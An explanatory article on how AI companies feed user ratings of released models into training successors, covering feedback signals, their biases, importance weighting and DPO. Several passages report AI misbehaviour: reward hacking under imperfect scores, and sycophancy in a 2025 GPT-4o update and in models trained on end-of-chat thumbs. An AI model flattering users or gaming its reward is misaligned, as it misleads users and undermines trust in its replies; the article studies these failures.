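# How AI labs train new models on user feedback given to earlier ones

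## How ratings of a released model reach the training of the next one

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, programs that generate text in reply to what a user types. The companies that make these assistants update or replace the models several times a year. Millions of people use each version, and the companies record what users ask, what the model writes and how users react, for example by giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, requesting another answer or typing a complaint. The companies use some of these records to train the next version.

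The records are valuable because users bring requests that no hired tester would think of. However, the ratings are for replies from a model that the company is about to retire, and its successor will write different replies.

### From the click to the training run

Suppose a tenant pastes a lease into an assistant and asks for a three-sentence summary. The assistant writes three paragraphs, and the tenant clicks thumbs-down.

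When a user rates a reply, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation around it, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that the company also stores the whole conversation, for up to five years, and removes the link to the user's identity before using it. The parts of such a record that matter for the next model are the prompt, the reply, the version that wrote the reply and the user's reaction. Stored records of this kind are called logged feedback. The earlier version that wrote the reply is the logging model, and the version now in training is the new model.

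A language model assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt, and the reply the tenant saw is one sample from that distribution. A model viewed as a rule for assigning these probabilities is called a policy. In a simplified example with only two possible replies to the lease request, the logging model gives a long summary a probability of 0.8 and a short one 0.2. Training on the thumbs-down should shift probability towards the short summary.

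OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains a model after pre-training it on a large body of text. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good replies written by people or existing models. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies to a set of prompts and each reply receives a score, called a reward. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and their relative weights shape the resulting model.

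People cannot score every reply in a long training run, so companies train a second model, called a reward model, to do it. It takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a score that predicts how people would judge the reply. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method used for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. OpenAI then trained the reward model so that the gap between two replies' scores predicted how likely a contractor was to prefer the higher-scoring one. For a gap of *d*, that probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), so a gap of 2 means about 88%.

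Such a model is a rough stand-in for the people behind it. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose rankings had played no part in the training, the models predicted the preferred reply 69.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning that pushes hard on an imperfect score tends to turn up replies that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. The usual brake is a KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), a cost that grows as the new model's reply probabilities move away from those of a reference model. For InstructGPT the reference was the supervised fine-tuned model, and training maximised, on average over replies,

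reward − β × ln(*p* / *q*)

where *p* is the probability that the model in training gives the reply, *q* is the reference model's probability for it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (The full objective also had an optional term to preserve skills from pre-training.) If the reference model gives the short lease summary 0.2 and training has raised it to 0.9, each short summary now costs about 1.5β. Its reward has to be worth that much for the change to pay.

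### Four routes into training

The tenant's thumbs-down can enter this process at several points, and a company may use more than one.

The most direct method uses the rating itself as the training label. A reply rated thumbs-down becomes an example of a bad response to its prompt, used either to adjust the new model's probabilities or to train a reward model that predicts thumbs. A reward model trained on users' own reactions, rather than paid annotators' judgements, is called a user-signal model. Meta has built several for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that estimate, for example, how likely a reply is to earn a thumbs-up. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs data to its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model had become sycophantic,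 meaning that it agreed with, praised or validated users more than the facts or good judgement supported.

A company that trusts users to notice bad replies but not to judge them can use their ratings just to select conversations for paid annotators, whose judgements become the training labels. One example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than four months after ChatGPT. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI tried to reduce invented facts by collecting ChatGPT data "flagged by users as being not factual", along with "additional labeled comparison data", to train its reward models. OpenAI did not specify who made the comparisons or whether they included the flagged replies. Paid labellers are the most likely source, since elsewhere in the report the company describes its reward model as a predictor of the average labeller's preference. How much the flags helped is also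 unknown. OpenAI reported that its measures against invented facts raised accuracy from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%, but those measures included a separate method in which GPT-4 found and rewrote its own errors.

A company can also discard the original reply and its rating and keep only the prompt. It then gives the prompt to current models and has annotators or a reward model score the new replies. InstructGPT was trained this way. Its prompts came mainly from customers who had tried earlier InstructGPT versions in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models, where a recurring notice told them that their data could be used to train later models. Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 prompts from any one customer and excluded data from customers' live applications. About 40 contractors wrote example replies and ranked the models' replies. The reward model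 was trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, while reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels, only the reward model's scores. Customers thus supplied most of the tasks, but contractors set the standard for a good reply. The InstructGPT paper acknowledges that a contractor who reads only the prompt may misjudge what its author wanted. A company using this method can still use customers' ratings to choose which prompts to keep.

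Finally, companies can use people's reactions to test a finished candidate model. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions and compares their behaviour. OpenAI runs small A/B tests before a full release and looks at thumbs, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Meta's tests lasted seven days each, and seven of the eight versions that Nie and colleagues tested after the public launch raised user engagement. These tests don't change the model itself, but they influence which version ships. That version usually becomes the starting point or point of comparison for later work, so users' tastes can shape successive models even when no rating is used as a reward.

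### On-policy and off-policy data

On-policy data are replies written by the model the company is training, while off-policy data are replies from a different model, such as an earlier version.

In the lease example, suppose that after some training the new model gives the short summary a probability of 0.9 and the long one 0.1. Suppose also that the short summary leaves out the notice period, which a tenant would badly want to know. The log contains only one rating, a thumbs-down on the long summary. Training on it makes the new model less likely to write a reply that it already seldom writes. The log has no ratings of the short summary, so training doesn't penalize the missing notice period. With on-policy data, most of the rated replies would be short summaries, and someone would eventually object to the omission.

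Engineers can measure the mismatch for a single reply by dividing the new model's probability of giving it by the logging model's. This ratio is called an importance weight. For the long summary it is 0.1 / 0.8, or 0.125, so the new model gives that reply an eighth as often as the logging model did. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is now used on. It can affect prompts as well as replies, because people ask different things of a model once they have learned what it can do.

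Ratings of a released model are nearly always off-policy by the time a company trains on them. Users can rate a version only after its release, and filtering, annotation and training all come later. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so even a fairly recent rating could refer to a version no longer in service. Even if the new model starts as an exact copy of the rated one, the first training steps make the two differ. Often it starts from a different pre-trained model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model went on sale in the European Union, states that the company did not train GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with that model, but did train it on interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. This implies that any assistant replies in those interactions came from other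 models. The summary also states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of any earlier model.

This problem affects the four routes to different degrees. It is greatest when companies use old ratings as labels, because those ratings were given to the earlier model's replies. Reusing only the prompts avoids most of the problem if the new model writes the fresh replies. An A/B test also avoids it, because users react to the candidate model itself. Companies can also shorten the delay. Nie and colleagues rebuilt part of their training data from the latest user traffic at each update to stay close to on-policy conditions, in which a model trains on its own replies. The coding company Cursor has cut its cycle to hours.

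### What the companies disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all say they train on consumers' conversations or reserve the right to, but their terms differ. OpenAI trains on them unless the user opts out. Anthropic used to require users to opt in, but in September 2025 it switched to a setting that users have to turn off (Wheeler, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, 2025). Google trains on chats with its Gemini apps while the Keep Activity setting is on (*Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, 2026). Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would train its models on questions people ask its assistant. xAI, which now does business as SpaceXAI, lets users opt out. By default, OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' conversations.

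Rating a response can let a company train on a conversation even if the user has opted out, and probably few of the users who opted out know this. OpenAI may train on such conversations, and X, the social network that carries Grok, warns that Grok's thumbs buttons have the same effect. When a user with Keep Activity off sends Google feedback, it includes up to 24 hours of preceding chats, which staff may review and Google may use to improve its machine-learning technology. Anthropic describes a similar exception for business customers on a companion page also titled *Is my data used for model training?*.

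The EU's AI Act has led companies to disclose a little more. They must publish a summary of each general-purpose model's training data, and the template includes questions on whether they used data from user interactions, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic answered "yes" both for interactions with the model itself and for its other products, and named thumbs and feedback buttons as one way that chats reach training. The summary has the same date as the model's release, so public use can hardly explain the first "yes". It may refer to employees' use of internal versions, which Anthropic also mentions as a source of data. Meta answered "yes" to both questions in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark, but gave almost no detail. SpaceXAI did the same in its *Public Summary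 of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), but added that it used anonymised records of work done in Cursor to turn Grok 4.5 into Grok 4.6. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists user chats with Gemini apps as training data, and human-preference data as part of the later stages of training.

In much of this, companies say only that they "may" train on rated conversations, which permits the practice without confirming that it happens or explaining how. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) graded 38 of the EU summaries, gave mostly Cs for transparency and lower marks for usefulness, and objected to this sort of wording in particular.

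OpenAI and Meta have made most of the firm statements about what happens to a rating. OpenAI has confirmed the thumbs-based reward in one GPT-4o update, and its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes thumbs data as an ordinary part of teaching its models to apply its principles. Meta's researchers have published a full account, but it covers the company's chat characters, not Muse Spark. Google says that human reviewers assess some chats and suggest better replies, which it uses to improve its models. This is close to the annotator route, but Google does not say that a thumbs-down determines which chats are reviewed. It is reasonable to guess that Anthropic, Google and xAI also turn some users' ratings into rewards, but this is unconfirmed. The "preference data" that Anthropic and Google list could come from users, paid annotators or both.

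## What users' ratings and behaviour record, and what they miss

Users can tell a company what they thought of a reply, for example by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, or the company can infer it from what they do next. Users rarely give their opinion, whereas their behaviour is plentiful but harder to interpret, because most of it has more than one explanation.

### The signals

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a judgement of one reply, usually given while the conversation is still open. Most replies are never rated. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use internally. The 372 people in the sample sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. Ratings were slightly more common in other products. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*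 (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) found that users rated fewer than 2% of the reports from Asta, the Allen Institute for AI's research assistant. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports 690 votes on 27,587 comments, or 2.5%, for a public tool that writes review comments on research papers.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also doesn't record the user's reason. A language model sorted the review tool's 283 downvoted comments by likely cause and attributed 71% to false alarms, nitpicking and unreasonable requests for detail. It attributed another 6% to errors in converting the uploaded file to text, which retraining the reviewer might not fix.

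Emoji reactions are rarer still. In Meta's AI assistant, users can press and hold a reply and choose a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, put the rate at about 0.1% of messages. Hearts arrive as quickly as thumbs but tend to reflect warmth. They are concentrated in conversations where people bond with the AI, ask for recommendations or want help with personal writing, and people often use them to end a chat on a friendly note.

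Some assistants occasionally show a user two replies to the same request and ask which is better. Because the same person judges both, the choice depends more on the replies than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply does, and the company gets it immediately. The company also decides how often to show a pair. OpenAI looks at these choices in its A/B tests but has not said how often users make them. A choice records only which reply the user preferred, so picking the better of two bad summaries leaves the same record as picking the better of two good ones.

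Users can ask for another reply with one click, and often do so seconds after seeing the first. This may well mean that the first reply disappointed them, and Nam and colleagues suggest studying high regeneration rates as a possible sign of struggle. In a role-play, though, the user may just want the story to take a different turn. Nie and colleagues mention regeneration among the behaviours they saw in Meta's character chats, but they publish no rate for it and don't list it among the signals they tested.

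After every reply, a company can record whether the user writes again. Nie and colleagues counted a conversation as continuing if the user sent another message within ten minutes, and took this as a sign of an engaging reply. That makes sense for entertainment, but at work another message can mean the reply did not help, because people tend to stop writing once their problem is solved. About two-thirds of conversations with Google's coding assistant went beyond the first message. Those in which the developer sounded unhappy ran to about ten turns, compared with six for happy ones and four for neutral ones.

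When an assistant edits a document or program, the user keeps or undoes nearly every change, often within seconds. These decisions affect the user's own work, which is some reason to take them seriously. Nam and colleagues note that acceptance is less useful in a chat, because a conversational answer often contains nothing to accept. Early decisions can also mislead, since a programmer may accept a change and rewrite it an hour later. Even a click can be ambiguous. Some users of the paper-review tool probably marked comments as resolved because they disagreed with them, not because they had fixed the problem. Users resolved 4.9% of comments overall, but 41% of those they had downvoted and 24% of those they had upvoted.

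The slowest signal is whether a person comes back another day. Companies can observe this for every user they can recognise, but it takes days or weeks. By then the user may have read hundreds of replies, and it is hard to tell which ones affected the decision. The quality of the replies seems to be only part of the cause. At Asta, 62.3% of users returned after a report rated high quality by a language model, and 54.7% after one rated low quality.

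Products can have their own useful signals. Asta's reports link to the papers they discuss, and users of its paper-search tool clicked at least one link in 15% or more of reports. Haddad and colleagues chose these clicks over thumbs ratings as their main measure of success, partly because clicks predicted a return visit at least as well. Companies can also check the user's next message for praise or complaints. In Google's coding logs, about 8% of messages contained either.

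### Who rates, and what silence means

Because so few users rate replies, the ratings can differ systematically from what users as a whole thought. This selection bias can be large even when every rating is sincere. Suppose 70% of users are pleased with a reply. If 1% of the pleased users and 3% of the displeased ones rate it, then 0.7% of all users click thumbs-up and 0.9% click thumbs-down, so only 44% of the ratings are positive. If pleased users are more likely to rate, the ratings overstate satisfaction instead. To correct the bias, the company would need to know how often each group rates, but it can't calculate this from the log, which doesn't record what the other users thought.

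Written comments have a similar problem. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) compared comments in two software surveys with the satisfaction scores that the same people gave. Positive comments went with high scores, but negative comments did not reliably go with low ones. Many people who liked the product used the comment box to report a problem, probably hoping that someone would fix it.

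The most common response is no feedback at all, which does not necessarily mean disapproval. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of users' messages and explained that satisfied people often just leave. A tenant may close the window after copying a good lease summary or after giving up on a bad one, and the logs look the same. This ambiguity carries over into training. Han and colleagues built a model to predict love reactions and treated every reply without a heart as a negative example. Users gave one heart per thousand messages, so many good replies must have been among the negatives.

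Who gives feedback can also change over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched a year of Claude conversations that users had submitted with feedback for cases where the assistant risked distorting someone's beliefs or taking over personal decisions. Such cases became more common, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released new models. The researchers could not tell whether the models had changed, whether users had come to trust AI more, or whether different people had started giving feedback.

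Thumbs-up rates also depend on what people use an assistant for. Suppose two versions are equally good at everything, and users of either give a thumbs-up to 0.5% of replies about work and 2% of replies in casual chat. If version B launches with a voice feature that attracts more casual chat, its overall thumbs-up rate will be higher even though it is no better.

| | Share of replies in casual chat | Thumbs-up rate for work | Thumbs-up rate for chat | Overall thumbs-up rate |
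|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 20% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Version B | 50% | 0.5% | 2% | 1.25% |

Version B gets 56% more thumbs-ups per reply, although nobody has received a better answer. The company can avoid mistaking this for an improvement by comparing the two versions separately on work and on casual chat. Random assignment in an A/B test also helps, because the two groups start out wanting the same things. But if version B's style invites small talk, its group will drift towards casual chat during the test, which will raise its overall rate.

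### Four biases in Meta's character chats

Nie and colleagues ran into this problem and three others when they trained user-signal models on people's reactions to Meta's AI characters. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied a lot between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model trained on such data can predict reactions by recognising the kind of conversation, without learning much about what makes a reply good.

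Users also often gave no thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question, then reacted to the concrete answer that followed. In the lease example, an assistant might first ask whether the tenant cares more about the rent or the notice period, but the summary that followed would get all the credit. Models trained on these ratings favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions.

Users gave many thumbs-ups at the end of a conversation, where thanks, compliments and wishes for a good night are common. A model trained on these ratings can learn to score flattery highly, and the Meta team linked this to the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.

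The models also relied too much on the mood of earlier turns. Someone who has enjoyed the conversation so far may well click thumbs-up on an ordinary reply. A model that has learned this can predict ratings quite well, but it is little help in choosing between two replies to the same message, since both follow the same conversation.

The Meta paper gives no measurements of these biases, but they were serious enough that the team decided against using the models as direct rewards in reinforcement learning and used two of them only to help select training examples. The signals still had some value, since in a small study, predictions of whether users would continue or click thumbs-up largely agreed with a reward model trained on annotators' preferences.

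### Reactions and returning users

If people who react warmly to an assistant also keep using it, their reactions may be an early sign of lasting satisfaction. Han and colleagues tested for this link among new users of Meta's AI assistant by comparing each person's reactions on the first day with whether they were active between 8 and 14 days later. Their statistical model adjusted for several other differences between users, including how many prompts they sent on the first day and how often they generated images.

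The results are odds ratios. The odds of returning are the probability of returning divided by the probability of not returning, and an odds ratio of 1.08 means the odds are 8% higher. The last column below converts each ratio for a group in which half the users would otherwise return.

| First-day reaction | Odds ratio for a rise of 10 percentage points | Return rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
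| Love reaction | 1.08 | 51.9% |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 | 51.2% |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 | 48.2% |

All three were statistically significant, and the love reaction had the strongest positive link, which was one reason the team chose to train on it. But ten percentage points is a very large change in something so rare. The figures probably refer to the share of replies that got each reaction. If so, a ten-point rise means one more love reaction for every ten replies, while the average is one per thousand. If a company doubled that average, and the link were causal and held at such low rates, the odds of returning would rise by less than 0.1%.

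There is also good reason to doubt that the link is causal. People who want company from an assistant probably give more hearts and return more often, whatever the quality of the replies. Adjusting for the number of prompts doesn't remove that difference, because two people can send the same number of prompts for different purposes. People who are in a good mood or enjoy the novelty of AI might also give more hearts and return more often. A new version could therefore get more hearts by saying goodbye more affectionately without making users any more satisfied.

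Returning is an uncertain sign of satisfaction. People come back out of habit, because their employer pays for the product, or because they are still trying to solve a problem the assistant failed to solve last time. In Google's coding logs, developers who sounded happier in one four-week period were more likely to use the assistant in the next, but the correlation was only 0.15. Han and colleagues call their signals practical proxies and don't claim to measure satisfaction directly. A randomised trial can show that a new version causes more people to return, but a new version usually changes many things at once, so the trial wouldn't show that the extra hearts were responsible.

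### When better help gets a lower rating

Even if every user rated every reply honestly, the ratings would record only how helpful the reply seemed to them. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

An October 2026 experiment from Microsoft Research shows how much a rating can differ from a result. For *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) recruited American workers online to write two professional briefs with the help of GPT-5.3. One was about a four-day week for city employees, and the other was about introducing hybrid work at a client company. The analysis covered 297 people and their 594 briefs.

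For the first brief, a randomly chosen group of 153 people got a planning aid. After they typed a request, the software asked them to specify the message, the reader, the result they wanted and the scope. A second panel then offered ways to analyse the problem, structures for the text and points to consider before the AI wrote a draft. The other 144 people used the same chat window and editor without the planning panels. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

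GPT-5.4 scored the essays from 1 to 4 on seven criteria, after the researchers removed the formatting so that headings and lists wouldn't affect the scores. The planning group's first essays scored 0.09 points higher on average, or 0.29 standard deviations. Their second essays, written without the aid, still scored 0.07 points higher. In a follow-up survey three days later, which 159 people answered, 65% of the planning group could name the topic of their first essay, compared with 46% of the others.

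Yet the planning group rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control and reported a higher mental load. If Microsoft had chosen between the two versions on helpfulness ratings alone, it would have dropped the version that produced better essays.

These people did not necessarily misjudge the tool. The planning group spent 28 minutes on the first brief and the others spent 16, and a busy worker might reasonably decide that a slightly better essay wasn't worth 12 more minutes. But the planning group could not easily weigh this up, because they rated the AI straight after the first task and never saw the essay they would have written without the aid. They could feel the extra effort, but only someone comparing essays across the two groups could see the improvement.

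The evidence on essay quality has some weaknesses. The researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance, and GPT-5.4's scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters (a correlation of 0.66). But human raters who read 107 of the essays favoured the planning group by a wider margin, though they saw the formatting. The helpfulness ratings came from a survey that everyone was asked to complete, so the kind of selection bias that affects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a real product can't explain the gap.

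Other studies show similar gaps. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of AI help with writing about gratitude, 110 participants rated prompts from the AI and on average liked about 87% of those they rated. The number they liked was not significantly linked to changes in their life satisfaction or mood, though a study of that size could miss a weak link. Sharma and colleagues found that, among Claude conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions had a higher rate of thumbs-up than average.

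### Deliberately false feedback

Some ratings are dishonest. A person or an organised group may praise bad replies or mark down good ones, as a joke or to push the next model towards their own views. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial" but don't estimate how often this happens. Because honest ratings are rare, a few false ones can be a large share of the total. In a log with 200 sincere ratings, 50 false ones would make up a fifth of the data. Companies can limit how much any one account contributes, look for unusual patterns of clicking, and check samples of the ratings with paid annotators. None of these methods reliably separates a dishonest user from a sincere one with unusual tastes. Han and colleagues kept adversarial examples in their training data, partly because heavy filtering could have introduced other biases. They relied on a separate safety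 reward to limit the damage.

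## Training directly on an older model's rated replies

The simplest way to use logged feedback is to train the new model to imitate the old replies that users liked. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on examples selected by user ratings, and it needs no reward model or newly generated replies.

A new model trained to imitate the replies users liked picks up the old model's habits as well as the users' preferences. Suppose the log holds 1,000 rated lease summaries, 800 long and 200 short, and users like 30% of the long ones and 70% of the short ones. The long summaries then get 240 thumbs-ups and the short ones get 140, so a model that imitates the liked replies will write long summaries 63% of the time, although users clearly prefer short ones. It also learns nothing from the thumbs-downs. Imitation can do wider damage if the old replies are very unlike the new model's own. *Don't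 Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) cites earlier work in which this kind of training weakened models' ability to generalise and made them forget things.

### Reweighting the log

A company can correct for the old model's habits by giving more weight to replies that the new model would write more often than the logging model did. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, developed this approach for systems such as search engines and ad placement. They called it counterfactual because it estimates how users would have reacted if a different system had been choosing what to show them. For a log of *n* rated replies, the estimate of the new model's average reward is

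(1/*n*) × the sum of *r* × (*p* / *b*)

where *r* is the rating of a reply and *p* / *b* is its importance weight, the new model's probability *p* divided by the logging model's *b*. A reply turns up in the log with frequency *b*, so multiplying by *p* / *b* makes it count as often as it would if the new model had been answering.

Applied to the 1,000 lease summaries, the weights give these results.

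| Reply | Number in log | Thumbs-ups | Importance weight | Weighted thumbs-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long summary | 800 | 240 | 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 | 30 |
| Short summary | 200 | 140 | 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 | 630 |

The weighted thumbs-ups come to 660 per 1,000 replies, so the new model should please 66% of users, compared with 38% for the logging model. The lab can make this estimate without showing the new model to any users.

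The estimate is right on average only under two conditions. First, the company must know the logging model's probability for each reply. Swaminathan and Joachims have the system record this probability when it gives the reply. A company that still has the old model can recalculate it, but only if it also kept the exact settings and hidden instructions used for that reply.

Second, the logging model must have had some chance of writing every reply the new model might give. If it never wrote a one-sentence summary, the log has no ratings of one, and no weight can make up for that. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that when a logging system never tries some outputs, learning from its log can fall short of the best result however large the log grows. Assistants often rule out the least likely words as they write, which gives many possible replies a probability of exactly zero.

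The numbers a company assigns to ratings also matter. If a thumbs-down counts as −1 and a thumbs-up as 0, the highest possible estimate is 0, and a model can reach it by giving no probability to any reply in the log, whatever it writes instead. If a thumbs-down counts as 0 and a thumbs-up as 1, a model that does this gets the lowest possible estimate.

### Why the weights fail on long text

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The importance weight is therefore also a product, with one ratio for each token, so small differences between the two models multiply.

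If the logging model chooses evenly between two words at every token, and the new model favours one of them by 55% to 45%, each token's probability ratio, new to old, is 1.1 or 0.9. The ratios average 1, and their squares average 1.01. If the tokens are independent, the squared weight of a 500-token reply averages 1.01^500, or about 145. Dividing the number of ratings by this average, called the second moment, roughly measures how much information the weighted log contains. By this measure, a log of 100,000 rated replies contains about as much information as 690 ratings of the new model's own replies, or about five if each reply is 1,000 tokens long.

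This happens because a handful of replies dominate the sum. In this example, a typical 500-token reply has a weight of about 0.08, while roughly one in a thousand has a weight above 90. If generous users happened to rate those few, the new model looks excellent.

Real tokens are not independent, and models are nearly certain about many of them, so the true figures will differ, but the basic problem remains. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training with replies from other models, shows that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with reply length and calls the plain method impractical. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) reports that in long records of AI agents at work, the weights can range over several orders of magnitude.

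Engineers have several ways to control the weights, and each biases the estimate in a different direction. The simplest is clipping, which replaces any weight above a chosen limit with that limit. With a limit of 2, the short summary's weight drops from 4.5 to 2, and the new model's estimated approval falls from 66% to 31%. That is lower than the logging model's 38%, so the company would reject a much better model. Swaminathan and Joachims combine clipping with a penalty for estimates that vary a lot from reply to reply. Training then favours models whose good scores have plenty of evidence behind them, which tend to be models similar to the old one.

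Another remedy, self-normalising, divides the weighted ratings by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of replies. If the log happened to hold 220 short summaries and 780 long ones, the plain estimate would rise to 72%, but the self-normalised one would stay at 66%. The method has a small bias that shrinks as the log grows, but it stops a model from improving its score by avoiding all the replies in the log. It does not recover lost information, so if three replies carry most of the weight, the estimate is still mostly an average of three ratings.

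A common alternative to multiplying all the ratios together is to weight each token by its own ratio alone. This keeps the weights moderate, but *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that it ignores how likely the new model was to have written the preceding words. The new model's word choices are then judged partway through sentences it might never have started. The paper proposes multiplying only the ratios up to and including the current token. This restores the correction for the preceding words with less variance than the full product, though the weights still grow towards the end of a long reply.

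Another method uses the geometric mean of the ratios, so that length no longer inflates the weight. *ReSPO* (2026) shows that this averaged weight can be far below the true one. If the logarithm of the ratio averages 0.01 per token, the true weight is 2.7 for a 100-token reply and about 22,000 for a 1,000-token reply, but the averaged weight is 1.01 for both.

These token-level methods come mainly from reinforcement learning, where the model being trained may be only a few training steps ahead of the version that wrote the replies. A released model and its successor can differ far more.

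### A test with eBay's star ratings

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues tried to train a new translation model on user ratings of an older model's translations. Shoppers on eBay's Spanish site could give one to five stars to machine translations of English product titles, and the team had 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. The old system always showed the translation it scored highest, so the log contained no alternative translations and no useful logging probabilities (how likely the old system was to show a given translation). The team therefore used a self-normalised method that needs only the new model's probabilities.

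They measured the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches one written by a person.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.38 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| Random ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| Learning to reproduce all logged translations | 34.47 |
| Learning to reproduce only those with five stars | 34.35 |
| Learning to reproduce a random selection of the same size | 34.16 |

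Using the stars as rewards worked no better than using random numbers. Training the model to imitate the old system's translations helped a great deal, but using only the five-star ones made no significant difference. The starting model had not been trained on product titles, and it seems to have benefited simply from training on the old system's translations of them.

The ratings were part of the problem. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles, their scores didn't correlate with the shoppers' scores. The experts didn't agree much with each other either, so product titles may be hard to rate. The team also tried a method that predicts ratings for unrated translations. The predicted ratings went up but the BLEU score barely moved, because the predictor rated translations with serious faults too highly.

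Shoppers' searches and clicks were more useful than their star ratings. Kreutzer and colleagues took 164,065 cases in which a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, and they rewarded the new model for using the shopper's search words. Its BLEU score rose to 34.52, and its translations contained 68% of the search words, compared with 63% after plain imitation and 46% at the start. The increase in search words is not very surprising, because the training rewarded it, but it came without any loss of quality. The signal was also more precise than a star rating because it applied to individual words.

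### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, without using importance weights or a separate reward model. It suits the side-by-side choices that some assistants offer their users. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the KL-penalised objective that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. For any reward *r*, the model that does best on that objective gives each reply the probability

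*p* = *q* × e^(*r*/β) / *Z*

where *q* is the reference model's probability, β is the strength of the KL penalty and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

*r* = β × ln(*p* / *q*) + β × ln *Z*

so every model implies a reward, which is high for the replies it gives more often than the reference model does. Nobody can calculate *Z*, because it is a sum over every possible reply. But it is the same for two replies to the same prompt and disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. The difference between the rewards of the preferred reply (1) and the rejected reply (2) is

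*d* = β × ln(*p*₁ / *q*₁) − β × ln(*p*₂ / *q*₂)

As with InstructGPT's reward model, the probability that a person prefers the first reply is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the first reply's implied reward minus the second's. DPO minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, ln(1 + e^(−*d*)), averaged over the pairs, with the preferred reply as the first. Each training step pushes the preferred reply's probability up and the rejected one's down, and it pushes harder when the implied rewards rank the pair in the wrong order.

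This formula doesn't use the logging model's probabilities, so DPO avoids the extreme weights but can't adjust for replies that are out of date. Training normally starts with the new model as a copy of the reference model, so *d* is 0 for every pair. A pair of long summaries that the new model would never write therefore gets the same initial weight as a pair it might write.

Much of DPO's push toward preferred replies can be wasted. DPO measures how many times likelier a reply has become, so a reply that starts at one in a billion can become a thousand times likelier and still appear only once in a million answers. *P²-DPO* (2026) goes further and argues that the training signal vanishes for preferred replies that the reference model would almost never write. This seems too strong for the start of training, when the new model and the reference model give each reply the same probability and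 the signal is at half its maximum. It is more plausible later, once the new model's probability for a preferred reply is many times the reference model's.

DPO can also stop too early. Suppose the reference model is a thousand times more likely to give the rejected reply than the preferred one, and training reduces this to ten times. DPO measures progress relative to the reference model, so after this hundredfold improvement it makes smaller updates, even though the model still strongly favors the rejected reply. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this "premature satisfaction".

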